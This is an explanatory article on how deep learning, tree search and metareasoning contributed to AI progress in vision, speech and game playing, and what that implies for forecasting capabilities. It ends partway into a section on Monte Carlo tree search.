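# Deep learning, Monte Carlo tree search and metareasoning in AI progress, and what they imply for predicting capabilities

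## Neural networks, tree search, metareasoning and the problem of prediction

Since about 2010, artificial intelligence (AI) has made large gains in image recognition, speech recognition, game playing, robotics and, more recently, mathematical reasoning. Much of this came from decades-old methods that became far more effective on faster computers. Deep learning trains neural networks, which are mathematical functions with very many adjustable numbers, to evaluate their inputs. Tree search works out the consequences of possible actions several steps ahead, and metareasoning decides which of those consequences are worth working out. How much each method contributed matters for predicting what AI systems will be able to do next, because a method that improves steadily with computing power is easier to forecast than one that depends on a new idea.

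The best-known program to combine neural networks with tree search is AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reported AlphaGo's 5–0 win over the European champion, and in 2017 the program beat the world champion, Ke Jie. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, discussed AlphaGo in *Stuart Russell*, a December 2018 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He attributed its success to an "amazing ability to evaluate the positions" and to metareasoning, which lets the program follow some lines of play very deeply and drop others very quickly.

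Russell said that AlphaGo evaluates positions so well that it would still play at a professional level if it could look no further than the position after its own next move. DeepMind reported a lower level in 2016, when the networks without any look-ahead played about as well as the best earlier Go programs, which played at a strong amateur level. Russell may have had a later version in mind. He also said that AlphaGo can look 40 to 60 moves ahead only because it is selective and ignores nearly all the possible continuations. How much attention a move deserves depends on how good it looks and how uncertain its value is. Suppose one move leads to a certain draw and another will probably lose but might win. The draw is better on present knowledge, but only more thought about the other move could change the decision.

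There are reasons to test this causal claim before accepting it. Russell has a stake in metareasoning, which he counts in *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017) among the work of the late 1980s and early 1990s that he is proudest of. His interviewer, Lex Fridman, objected that the word "metareasoning", while technically correct, suggests more power than AlphaGo has. The account also leaves out hardware, which could have contributed much of the improvement. Researchers could test the claim by switching off part of a program and measuring how much worse it plays, or by comparing advances that used different parts.

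### How a neural network learns

A neural network passes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph or the position of the stones on a Go board, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed rule, such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces the answer, which might be a score for each kind of object or a single number for the chance of winning. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning, compared them to knobs and said that a typical system might have hundreds of millions. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. Russell told Martin Ford, in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), that people would usually call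 a network deep if it had about four or more layers, and that some have a thousand or more.

Nobody sets the knobs by hand. Training starts from more or less arbitrary values, so the first answers are worthless, and then corrects them by means of a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the answers are. For the AlphaGo network that estimates who will win, the loss was the squared error: take the actual result z (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), subtract the network's estimate v, square the difference, and average over many positions. The learning procedure then computes the gradient. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose by a tiny amount. Moving every weight a small step the opposite way lowers the loss, and repeating this many times is gradient descent. In symbols, with w for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size:

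w(new) = w(old) − η × (gradient of L at w(old))

A network with a single weight, w, can show the arithmetic. It multiplies its input by w, and its only training example is the input 2 with the correct answer 6. If w starts at 1, the network answers 2, and the loss is (6 − 2)² = 16. The gradient is −16, so the loss falls as w rises. With a step size of 0.1, w moves to 2.6, the answer becomes 5.2, and the loss drops to 0.64. Further steps bring w close to 3. Real training adjusts all the weights together in the same way, usually on a small random batch of examples at a time.

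A network can reach a low loss on its training examples by memorising them and still fail on new ones. Russell told Ford that the procedure adjusts the connections until the network gets the training examples right, and "if you're lucky" it also gets new ones right. He said that the theory of when many layers help was only beginning, and that to a large extent the success was "still a kind of magic". Engineers therefore mostly find out what a network can learn by training it.

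### Why no program searches the whole tree

A search tree starts from the present situation. One branch leads from it for each available action, further branches lead on from there for each possible reply, and so on until the game ends. If every position offers b moves and the game lasts d moves, the tree contains about b^d sequences. Silver and colleagues give b as roughly 35 and d as 80 for chess, and 250 and 150 for Go. That makes more than 10^123 sequences in chess and nearly 10^360 in Go. (Distinct Go positions are far fewer, about 10^170 according to Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, since many sequences lead to the same position.)

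Faster computers help little with this. Each extra move of look-ahead multiplies the work by b, so a machine a thousand times as fast lets a chess program that examines every move look only about two moves further ahead, and a Go program just over one. The program has to search a smaller tree instead, and Silver and colleagues describe two ways to do so. It can stop at some depth and estimate the outcome from there instead of searching further. It can also consider only the few moves that look likely in each position. Looking six moves ahead in chess means examining about 1.8 billion sequences if the program considers every move, but only 729 if it considers three moves per position.

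Both shortcuts depend on judgement, because an inaccurate estimate misleads the search and a move the program leaves out may be the winning one. Hand-written evaluation rules worked well enough for chess, but many researchers thought Go was too complex for such rules to be usable. Neural networks can supply both judgements. A value network estimates the expected outcome from a position, and a policy network gives each possible move a probability of being worth choosing.

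Even with good networks, a program has to decide which part of the tree to search next. Metareasoning is deciding which computations to perform and when to stop and act. Russell's rule in *Defining Intelligence* is to do the computations that one expects to improve the final decision fastest, which is why a chess player doesn't work out how to exploit a bad reply that the opponent will never make.

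### Computing power and playing strength

The usual unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to set a system's parameters, which the developer does once. Inference compute is the number used each time the trained system produces an answer, move or action. The largest training runs of 2025 probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of an expert report for governments. Even if each of those operations could examine a complete game of Go, together they would cover less than one part in 10^330 of the game tree.

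The same trained network can use very different amounts of inference compute. Evaluating a position once takes a single pass through its layers, while a search that calls the network ten thousand times takes ten thousand passes, with no further training. Limits on inference are much older than deep learning. When Russell wrote a chess program as a schoolboy in 1975, the computer at Imperial College gave him eight seconds of processor time. Reading in his punched cards took five, which left three seconds, enough for one move. So a statement about how well a program plays is incomplete without the computing time per move.

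For playing strength itself, the common scale is the Elo rating, on which the difference between two ratings gives the expected score. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If one player leads by D points, the usual formula for that player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 0.316), or about 0.76. The rating table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, has the same value. In chess, a score of 76% might mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws. In Go, where draws are rare, the expected score is close to the probability of winning.

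Only differences between ratings are meaningful on this scale, so ratings from two separate groups of players can't be compared unless some players from each group have played each other. The scale also works badly at the extremes, which makes it hard to rate the programs that improved most. If a program wins every game, its lead over its opponents has no definite value. FIDE's regulations treat the difference as indeterminate and assign a notional 800 points.

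### How people forecast capabilities

A capability forecast states what AI systems will be able to do by some date or with some amount of computing power. It is most useful when it includes a probability and a test that can later show whether it was right. For example, a forecaster could give a probability that a program will beat a professional at Go on the full-sized board, without a handicap, by 2020. "Computers will soon understand Go" is less useful because it includes no date, test or probability.

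The simplest way to predict a capability is to extend a measured trend. Suppose that the best Go programs gain 100 Elo points a year and stand 1,000 points below the champion. If the trend is linear, they will reach the champion's level in ten years. This method takes little theory and is easy to check, but it needs past data on the same measure and assumes that progress will continue at the same pace. A new combination of methods can break that assumption by adding several years' worth of points at once.

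Forecasters can ask experts instead of relying on a chart of past scores. Experts know about unpublished work and about obstacles that those scores don't reflect, but they tend to share assumptions, and their estimates can be too wide to be useful. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, said in a 1977 interview, which Russell quotes in *If We Succeed*, that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years".

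A forecaster can instead model the causes of progress by estimating how much computing power developers will buy, how much more efficiently algorithms will use it, how much data will be available and how much effort researchers will put in. The model then converts these estimates into performance using a fitted relation. In principle, this can anticipate a change of pace, which a straight line cannot. But each step adds error, and the model omits any cause its author didn't think of.

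In *If We Succeed*, Russell calls the conceptual breakthroughs that general-purpose AI still needs "inherently unpredictable". Yet he told Ford that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, basically demonstrated algorithms about 30 years old on increasingly powerful hardware, and that the recent successes in perception and speech also rested on ideas from the late 1980s and early 1990s. Similarly, he said in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that he found AlphaGo "a little bit disappointing" because its design is not that different from Deep Blue's, or even from that of a 1950s draughts program.

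Familiarity with old ideas was not enough to predict how well they would work in Go, even though a model of causes should predict well if so much progress consists of old ideas that finally got enough computing power and data. Russell said that he would have thought it unlikely that the kind of algorithm used for chess could scale up to Go. He and his colleagues expected a solution closer to human practice, one that splits the board into perhaps five to ten loosely connected regions, analyses each and then fits the analyses together. They already knew most of the parts of AlphaGo, but they could not tell how good learned evaluation would become or how much it would improve an old design.

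In 2026, how and why AI models acquire new capabilities is still "often difficult to predict, even for developers", according to the international report for governments quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. The report adds that scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, do not on their own reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, so a forecast can be right about a model's scores and still mislead about what they mean in practice.

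The advances since 2010 combined different techniques, which helps separate the contribution of each. Image and speech recognition relied on deep learning from large collections of examples, with little or no looking ahead. Go programs before AlphaGo had tree search and good rules for directing it, but much simpler learned judgement. AlphaGo combined tree search with deep networks and learned from both human games and self-play (games against itself). AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used no human games, and MuZero also had to learn a model of the effects of its actions. Robots have depended mainly on learned perception and control, often with practice in simulation. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, combine deep learning with heavy inference compute, usually without an explicit search tree. Some of them learn from experience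 how long to think.

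## Image and speech recognition

Image classifiers don't use look-ahead search, and speech recognisers use search only to put words together. Better search was not the main reason both improved sharply after 2010.

### How a convolutional network classifies a picture

A computer represents a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its amounts of red, green and blue. An image classifier has to turn these numbers into a label such as "leopard". This is hard because a leopard can appear anywhere in the picture, at any size and in any pose, so no single pixel is good evidence of one.

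A convolutional network detects small patterns anywhere in an image by sliding filters, which are small grids of weights, across it. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. For example, if a row of pixels has brightness 10, 10, 200, 200 and the filter has weights −1 and 1, the sums are 0, 190 and 0. The 190 marks the edge between dark and light. Training sets the weights by gradient descent, so programmers don't have to specify that edges matter.

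The best-known example is AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). Its input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer slides 96 filters across the picture, each computing a weighted sum over 11 by 11 pixels at a time, and replaces negative sums with zero. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. After training, some filters responded to edges at a particular angle and others to blobs of colour. Because a filter uses the same weights everywhere, the layer needs only about 35,000 of them. A layer of the same size with a separate weight for every pair of input and output would need more than 40 billion.

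The network then shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which makes the exact position of a pattern less important. Four more convolutional layers apply filters to the maps from the layer before, so they can detect combinations of simpler patterns. Finally, three ordinary layers combine the evidence from the whole picture into 1,000 scores, one for each category. A formula called softmax turns the scores s into probabilities p:

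p(i) = e^s(i) / (sum of e^s(j) over all categories j)

With only three categories and scores of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct category.

AlexNet does the same amount of computation for every picture, whether it shows a banana or one of more than a hundred dog breeds, which are harder to tell apart. It processes five overlapping patches of the picture and their mirror images, then averages the ten predictions. It has no mechanism for choosing which computations are worth doing, so metareasoning played no part in its success.

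### The 2012 ImageNet result

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million photographs from the web. Workers hired online sorted them into roughly 22,000 categories. From 2010 its organisers held an annual competition with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label is not among the program's five most probable answers.

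AlexNet had 60 million parameters. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it on two graphics processors, video-game chips that can do many multiplications at once. Training took five to six days, for about 90 passes through the images. AlexNet won the 2012 competition with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which averaged several classifiers built on hand-designed descriptions of image patches.

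The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on all 15 million ImageNet pictures. A single network trained only on the competition's data had an error of 18.2%, eight percentage points lower than the runner-up's, and averaging five such networks reduced the error to 16.4%. Depth also helped, since the network's first choice was right about two percentage points less often when Krizhevsky and colleagues removed any of the middle layers.

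With 60 million parameters and only 1.2 million images, the network could easily have memorised its examples. To reduce this risk, the three researchers trained it on randomly placed patches and mirror images of each photograph. Without the random patches, they would have had to use a much smaller network. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so that no unit can rely on particular others.

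Few of these ideas were new. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that the multilayer networks of the 1980s had disappointed because they needed far more labelled data and "hugely more computation". Most computer vision researchers had concluded instead that people must design vision systems by hand, and a leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because its use of neural networks offered no insight into design. A survey of vision experts in 2011 would probably have failed to predict the success of neural networks. The 2012 paper made a better forecast, that its results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". The forecast was right about the direction of progress but gave no date or number. New network designs also contributed,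 and later ones matched AlexNet with far less compute.

### Passing the human estimate

The winning entry's error rate fell to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The organisers then retired the classification contest. When machines passed humans depends on a human error rate of 5.1%, which is based on one person's results.

In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) measured human error on the challenge's images. Annotators used a web page that showed each test image beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each category. One annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images with up to five categories each and was wrong on 5.1% of them. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, was wrong on 6.8% of the same images. Another annotator practised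 on only 100 images and was wrong on 12.0% of 258 test images. Nearly half of these errors occurred because the annotator had not thought of the right category.

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error of 4.94% and claimed the first published result better than the human figure. The margin is too small to mean much, because the human figure comes from a sample of 1,500 images and is uncertain by about 1.1 points either way. Late 2015, when the error reached 3.57%, is a safer date for machines passing humans. But machines had already passed the less practised annotator in 2013, when the best error was about 11%. If an image counts as correct when either annotator got it right, the human error drops to 2.4% on the 204 images that both labelled, a level the contest winners reached only in 2017.

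People and networks with equal error rates also had different abilities. About 37% of the practised annotator's mistakes involved fine distinctions, such as breeds of dog, compared with 7% of GoogLeNet's. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's mistakes involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and the annotator made none of that kind. The annotator also spent only a moment on an easy picture but several minutes on a difficult dog, a flexibility the networks lacked. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* cautioned that its result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

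### Deep networks in speech recognition

A speech recogniser cuts a recording into frames of a few hundredths of a second and describes each frame by a short list of numbers, such as the strength of the sound at different pitches. Before deep learning, most systems combined two statistical models to turn the frames into words. A hidden Markov model handled the timing, and Gaussian mixtures measured how well each frame matched a given sound (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012, *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*).

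A hidden Markov model represents a word as a chain of states, roughly the beginning, middle and end of each sound in it. At every frame the model either stays in its present state or moves to the next, with a certain probability for each, so the same chain can fit slow and fast speech. The states are "hidden" because the recording contains only the sound, and the program has to infer which state produced it. For each state, a Gaussian mixture adds up several bell-shaped curves to estimate how likely that state is to produce a given frame. The recogniser then looks for the words that maximise

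P(sound | words) × P(words)

The first factor comes from the two models just described. The second comes from a language model, which estimates how likely people are to say those words in that order.

The deep network replaced only the mixtures. As Hinton and colleagues describe, it takes several frames at once and gives a probability for every state. The rest of the system stayed largely the same. It kept the hidden Markov model and still searched for the most probable words, so the change is a useful test of what learned judgement contributes.

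The standard measure of speech recognition errors is the word error rate, which is the number of words the program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If someone says "the cat sat on the mat" and the program writes "the cat sat on mat today", it has left out one word and added one, for an error rate of 2/6, or 33%.

*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reports that a deep network reduced the word error rate on recorded phone calls to 18.5%, from 27.4% with Gaussian mixtures, a reduction of about a third. The network had up to nine hidden layers (layers between input and output) and was trained on more than 300 hours of speech, according to *Feature engineering in context-dependent deep neural networks for conversational speech transcription* (Seide and colleagues, 2011).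 By 2013 the reduction on the Switchboard benchmark had passed 40%, and *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Seide, 2013) described it as arguably the largest gain from any single technology in speech recognition.

Most of the parts used in speech recognition were also old. Researchers had long combined neural networks with hidden Markov models, and the newer systems took their division of sounds into thousands of context-dependent states from older ones. In his interview with Ford, Russell called this "something of a surprise".

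### End-to-end systems and beam search

Later systems removed the hidden Markov model as well. An end-to-end recogniser is a single network, trained on recordings paired with transcripts, that turns sound into text. One common design produces text one piece at a time, computing the probability of each possible next piece from the sound and the text so far. End-to-end recognisers don't need a hand-made pronunciation dictionary, but they have to learn everything from examples. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio, more than 2,000 times the 300 hours used in 2011.

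The program must still search for the most probable sentence, because that sentence does not always begin with the most probable first word. With 1,000 possible words at each step, there are 10^30 sequences of ten words, too many to check. Most systems therefore use beam search. At each step, the program extends every partial sentence it has kept, ranks the results by total probability and keeps only the best few. The number it keeps is called the beam width.

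Suppose that someone says "they're here" and the network gives these probabilities:

| First word | Probability | Best next word | Probability of next word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| there | 0.40 | here | 0.40 | 0.160 |
| their | 0.35 | ear | 0.50 | 0.175 |
| they're | 0.25 | here | 0.90 | 0.225 |

With a beam width of one, the program keeps only "there" and outputs "there here". With a width of two, it keeps "there" and "their" and outputs "their ear". It needs a width of three to find the right answer, because with a narrower beam it drops "they're" before considering what comes next.

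Beam search is a form of search, but it follows a fixed rule and doesn't reason about which computations are worthwhile. Its designer chooses the width in advance, and the program uses that width for clear and unclear speech alike. Some versions also drop any candidate that scores too far below the best one, but that margin is fixed too. A program that used metareasoning would check whether extending "they're" could change the answer. It could, because the phrase might score as much as 0.25 and the best result so far is 0.175. A first word with a probability of 0.10 would not be worth extending, since further words can only lower its score. Beam search works well in speech recognition because the network's probabilities are usually good enough for a narrow search to find a good transcript.

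### The claims of human parity in speech

By 2016 the main test of conversational speech was a set of American phone calls from 2000. Its Switchboard part contains conversations between strangers on an assigned topic, and its CallHome part contains calls between friends and family. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), by researchers at IBM, traces the error rate on Switchboard from 14% a few years earlier to 8.0%, 6.6% and then 5.8%. (The 18.5% of 2011 came from a different set of calls, so it doesn't belong in this series.)

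*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reports that Microsoft's system had an error rate of 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome. Professional transcribers had error rates of 5.9% and 11.3% on the same calls. The system was highly engineered, combining several neural networks for the sounds with several others for the language.

The IBM researchers doubted the figures for human error and ran their own transcription test. Their transcribers had error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, while IBM's system scored 5.5% and 10.3%. By this standard, parity on Switchboard was close but "not achieved yet", and on CallHome it was "a distant dream". Microsoft reached 5.1% on Switchboard later in 2017.

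The two human error rates for CallHome, 11.3% and 6.8%, differ by 4.5 points, which is more than the gap between machine and human that either Microsoft (0.3 points) or IBM (3.5 points) measured there. Human error rates depend heavily on how carefully people transcribe, just as they depended on practice on ImageNet. A forecast that machines will reach "human level" by some year can therefore be right or wrong depending on which people they are compared with, so it needs to specify how the human score will be measured.

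The IBM researchers also explained that CallHome was harder for machines because nearly all the available training recordings were conversations between strangers, like those in Switchboard. Recognisers generally perform poorly on speech unlike their training data, so parity with humans on one kind of phone call was a poor predictor of parity even on another kind.

### How well benchmark scores carried over

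To test the same problem in vision, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website and a similar period and giving online workers the same instructions. Classifiers scored about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. The best one put the right label first on 82.9% of the old images and 72.2% of the new ones, while AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The best classifier's drop in top-5 accuracy was equivalent to about five years of progress.

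The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and a straight line fitted the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Networks that scored higher on the old test therefore tended to score higher on the new one, and each extra point on the old test predicted slightly more than one extra point on the new test. This counts against the suspicion that researchers had merely tuned their networks to the old test images, since the newest networks' scores would then have dropped the most. But the old scores did not show how far scores across the whole field would drop.

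Part of the drop came from the way the researchers chose the new images. They tried to match the old ones by how often workers agreed that a picture fitted its label. With only a few workers per picture, a poor example sometimes gets a high score by luck, so the new set can contain worse pictures than its scores indicate. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues corrected for this in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) and explained all but about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop. But *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports that people do about equally well on both sets, so the new pictures seem to have reduced the networks' accuracy more than people's. The networks' failure to carry their accuracy over to new images was probably real but much smaller than the raw drop.

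The labels are another problem. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected better labels and found that recent classifiers had improved substantially less than reported. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 images in the set researchers usually use to report scores. They judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the images show objects from more than one category. The annotators saw suggestions from AI models, which may have influenced them. Still, errors on this scale make small differences between top scores hard to interpret.

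EVA-02, the most accurate classifier tested, scores about 91% with either set of labels. But the figures imply that when the official label was wrong and another category fitted, EVA-02 still chose the official label at least a third of the time, so its score partly measures agreement with mistakes. With 1,000 categories to choose from, chance can't explain this. The network may have learned the original labellers' habits, or it may confuse the same lookalike species that they did.

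EVA-02 also relies heavily on an object's surroundings. When Volkov and colleagues cut out each object tightly, its accuracy fell from 91% to 58%. Some of the cut-outs were tiny, but accuracy was still only 78% on larger ones that kept more background and only one labelled object. Gemma 4, a language model that also accepts images, fell less on the tight cut-outs, from 75% to 60%. All the models did worse on toys, drawings and other stylised objects. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, scored 78% on the corrected labels, well below the specialised classifiers. However, it lost only about two points on stylised objects, while one of those classifiers lost nearly ten.

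Harder tests do not automatically solve the problem. ImageNet-Hard consists of pictures that classifiers tend to get wrong, and a good classifier will usually be marked wrong on a mislabeled picture. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard have wrong labels. Human judgment is no longer a reliable standard either. Volkov and colleagues describe a case study in which trained annotators reviewed difficult images on which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, disagreed with them. The annotators accepted the model's answer about half the time.

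The largest gaps in speech recognition are for speakers and conditions that are scarce in the training recordings. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so pronunciation must account for much of it. Noise and distance from the microphone also cause errors. In a 2018 research challenge using recordings of dinner parties in people's homes, the best entry still got more than 40% of the words wrong, a year after the claims of human parity on phone calls.

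Speech recognition for rare languages has improved more recently. In November 2025 Meta reported that its Omnilingual ASR system got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of more than 1,600 languages. These results are not comparable with the 5% word error rate on Switchboard, because one wrong letter makes a whole word wrong, so character error rates are usually lower than word error rates. Even by this easier measure, the error rate was 10% or higher for more than 300 languages.

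## Game programs that choose which moves to examine

A game program has less reliable estimates than a speech recogniser and far more continuations to consider, so choosing which ones to examine matters more. In the late 1980s Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of how much each step of a search is worth. A simpler rule, drawn from the mathematics of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, transformed computer Go in 2006.

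### The value of a computation

In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald treated each step of a search as a decision, just as a move on the board is. A step takes time and helps only if it leads to a better move, so its value is the expected improvement in the final decision minus a penalty for the time it takes.

Take the earlier example of a certain draw and a risky move, with a win counting as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Move A is a sure draw. Move B either wins or loses, and on present knowledge it has a 30% chance of winning. A program that stops here plays A and expects 0.5. Now suppose that one more computation would settle what happens after B. With probability 0.3 the program finds a win and plays B, and otherwise it falls back on A:

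0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65

The computation raises the expected result by 0.15. If the time it takes is worth 0.02, the computation has a net value of 0.13 and the program should perform it.

The same computation can be worth much less in another position. If A were worth 0.9 instead of 0.5, settling B would add only 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and if A were a sure win, settling B would add nothing. An uncertain move is worth examining only if the result could change which move the program chooses.

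In general, the new estimate of a move could take many values. Russell, in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a paper from about 1990, gives the benefit of examining a move other than the current favourite as

benefit = ∫ p(x) (x − α) dx, for x from α upwards

Here α is the value of the current favourite, and p(x) is the probability density of the other move's estimate after the computation. Results below α contribute nothing because the program would ignore them, and each result above α is weighted by how far it exceeds α. In the example, the only result above 0.5 is a win, which contributes 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15.

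*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to work from 1966 on how much a piece of information is worth to a decision maker. In 1968 the statistician I. J. Good proposed using a similar calculation to control the search in a chess program. Russell and Wefald later turned the idea into formulas that a game program could use during play.

### The Othello experiments

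The strongest chess, draughts and Othello programs of the 1990s all used alpha-beta search. It looks ahead to a fixed depth, assumes that each side will choose its best move, and skips branches that cannot affect the result. Suppose a program has found that move A is worth 5 points, and then finds that one reply to move B leaves it with 3. The opponent could choose that reply, so B is worth at most 3, and the program can skip the other replies to B.

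Alpha-beta never skips a branch that could affect the result, so it picks a move as good as a full search to the same depth would. This means it also examines branches that are very unlikely to matter, which Russell and Wefald's program, MGSS*, can skip. MGSS* keeps performing the computation with the highest net value until none has a positive value, then plays the move that looks best. In Othello, it soundly beat an alpha-beta program that used the same evaluation function, while examining significantly fewer positions.

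MGSS* generated all the replies to a position at once. For the later paper, Russell built a version called MGSS2 that generates them one at a time. If MGSS2 has examined three of an opponent's ten replies, it lowers its estimate of the position's value slightly, because one of the other seven may be worse for the program. It bases the size of this reduction on statistics from Othello positions. Often a few replies are enough, and the program can spend its time on other parts of the search. Russell's results against alpha-beta were as follows.

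| Depth of alpha-beta search | Wins, MGSS2 | Wins, alpha-beta | Positions, MGSS2 | Positions, alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

MGSS2 matched the shallow search while examining about a fifth as many positions, and did at least as well as the deeper one while examining about a sixtieth as many. Eight games are too few to show that it was the stronger player at depth 6, since a player no better than its opponent would win six or more about 14% of the time. The saving in positions is better evidence, but the saving in time may be smaller because MGSS2 has to do extra calculations to decide which position to examine. Russell called the results preliminary. He expected larger savings in more complex games such as Go, and thought the formulas would also suit backgammon, where a position can have thousands of possible successors.

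The method did not replace alpha-beta. Logistello, the Othello program that became much stronger than any human player in the 1990s, used alpha-beta with many refinements.

### Choosing computations as a decision problem

MGSS* values each computation as though it were the last one before the move, a shortcut that Russell and Wefald themselves showed to be untenable in general. Seeing what the shortcut leaves out requires an exact statement of the whole problem, which Hay and colleagues provided.

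They describe a metalevel decision process, "metalevel" because the decisions are about computations instead of moves. The state of the process is the list of computations performed so far, with their results. At each point the program can pay a cost c for another computation, which adds a result to the list, or it can stop. When it stops, it plays the move with the highest expected value. A rule for choosing among these options has the score

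(expected value of the move played) − c × (expected number of computations)

and the optimal rule is the one with the highest score. The shortcut in MGSS* corresponds to what Hay and colleagues call the myopic policy, which assumes that at most one more computation is possible. It tends to stop too early, because it often takes more than one result to change the choice of move.

For example, suppose that a program has an exact winning rate of 70% for move A and treats every winning rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely for move B. Each computation simulates one game after B. After s wins in n simulations, the estimate for B is (s + 1)/(n + 2). It starts at 1/2, and one win raises it only to 2/3, which is below 0.7. A single simulation therefore cannot change the choice, and the myopic program plays A at once. But two wins in a row, which have a probability of 1/3, would raise the estimate to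 3/4. A plan to simulate up to two games therefore raises the expected chance of winning by (0.75 − 0.70)/3, or about 0.017, before accounting for the time the simulations take.

Hay and colleagues proved that the optimal policy performs a computation whenever the myopic policy does, so the myopic policy sometimes stops too early but never too late. They also showed that, on average, the optimal policy performs no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the amount each computation subtracts from the payoff. In the example, knowing B's exact winning rate would be worth 0.045, so if each simulation subtracts 0.001, the average cannot exceed 45 simulations. In any one game, the limit is 207.

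Another of their results shows that a program can't always find the best move to examine by scoring each move using only what it knows about that move. Suppose that option A is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, option B is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and option C has a known value. If C is worth 0.2, examining B is pointless, since B would remain the best choice even at 0.25, while examining A gains 0.25 on average. If C is worth 1, examining A still gains 0.25 on average, but examining B gains 0.375. The best option to examine changes from A to B even though nothing about either has changed, so no rule that scores each option separately can get both cases right.

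Finding the optimal policy is usually infeasible. With 25 possible moves and at most 100 simulations, each a win or a loss, the program could reach more than 10^40 states of knowledge, even ignoring the tree below each move. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, preprint, July 2026) notes that solving the equations for the best allocation is generally as hard as solving the original search problem. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) states that even without a tree, finding the optimal way to divide a fixed number of trials among several slot machines is intractable.

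Practical metareasoning therefore has to use an approximation that takes much less computing than the computations it controls. Hay and colleagues proposed the "blinkered" policy, which can plan any number of computations ahead if they all concern the same move. It would account for the value of two wins in a row for B. In their tests with 25 options, it clearly did better than every other rule, counting both poor choices and the computing used for simulations.

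### Monte Carlo tree search

Alpha-beta and MGSS* both need an evaluation function to judge the positions where they stop looking ahead. In Go, the best evaluation functions known before the deep learning era judged positions at a beginner's level, according to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012). A simple count of territory can mislead, because the player with less territory often has a better strategic position.

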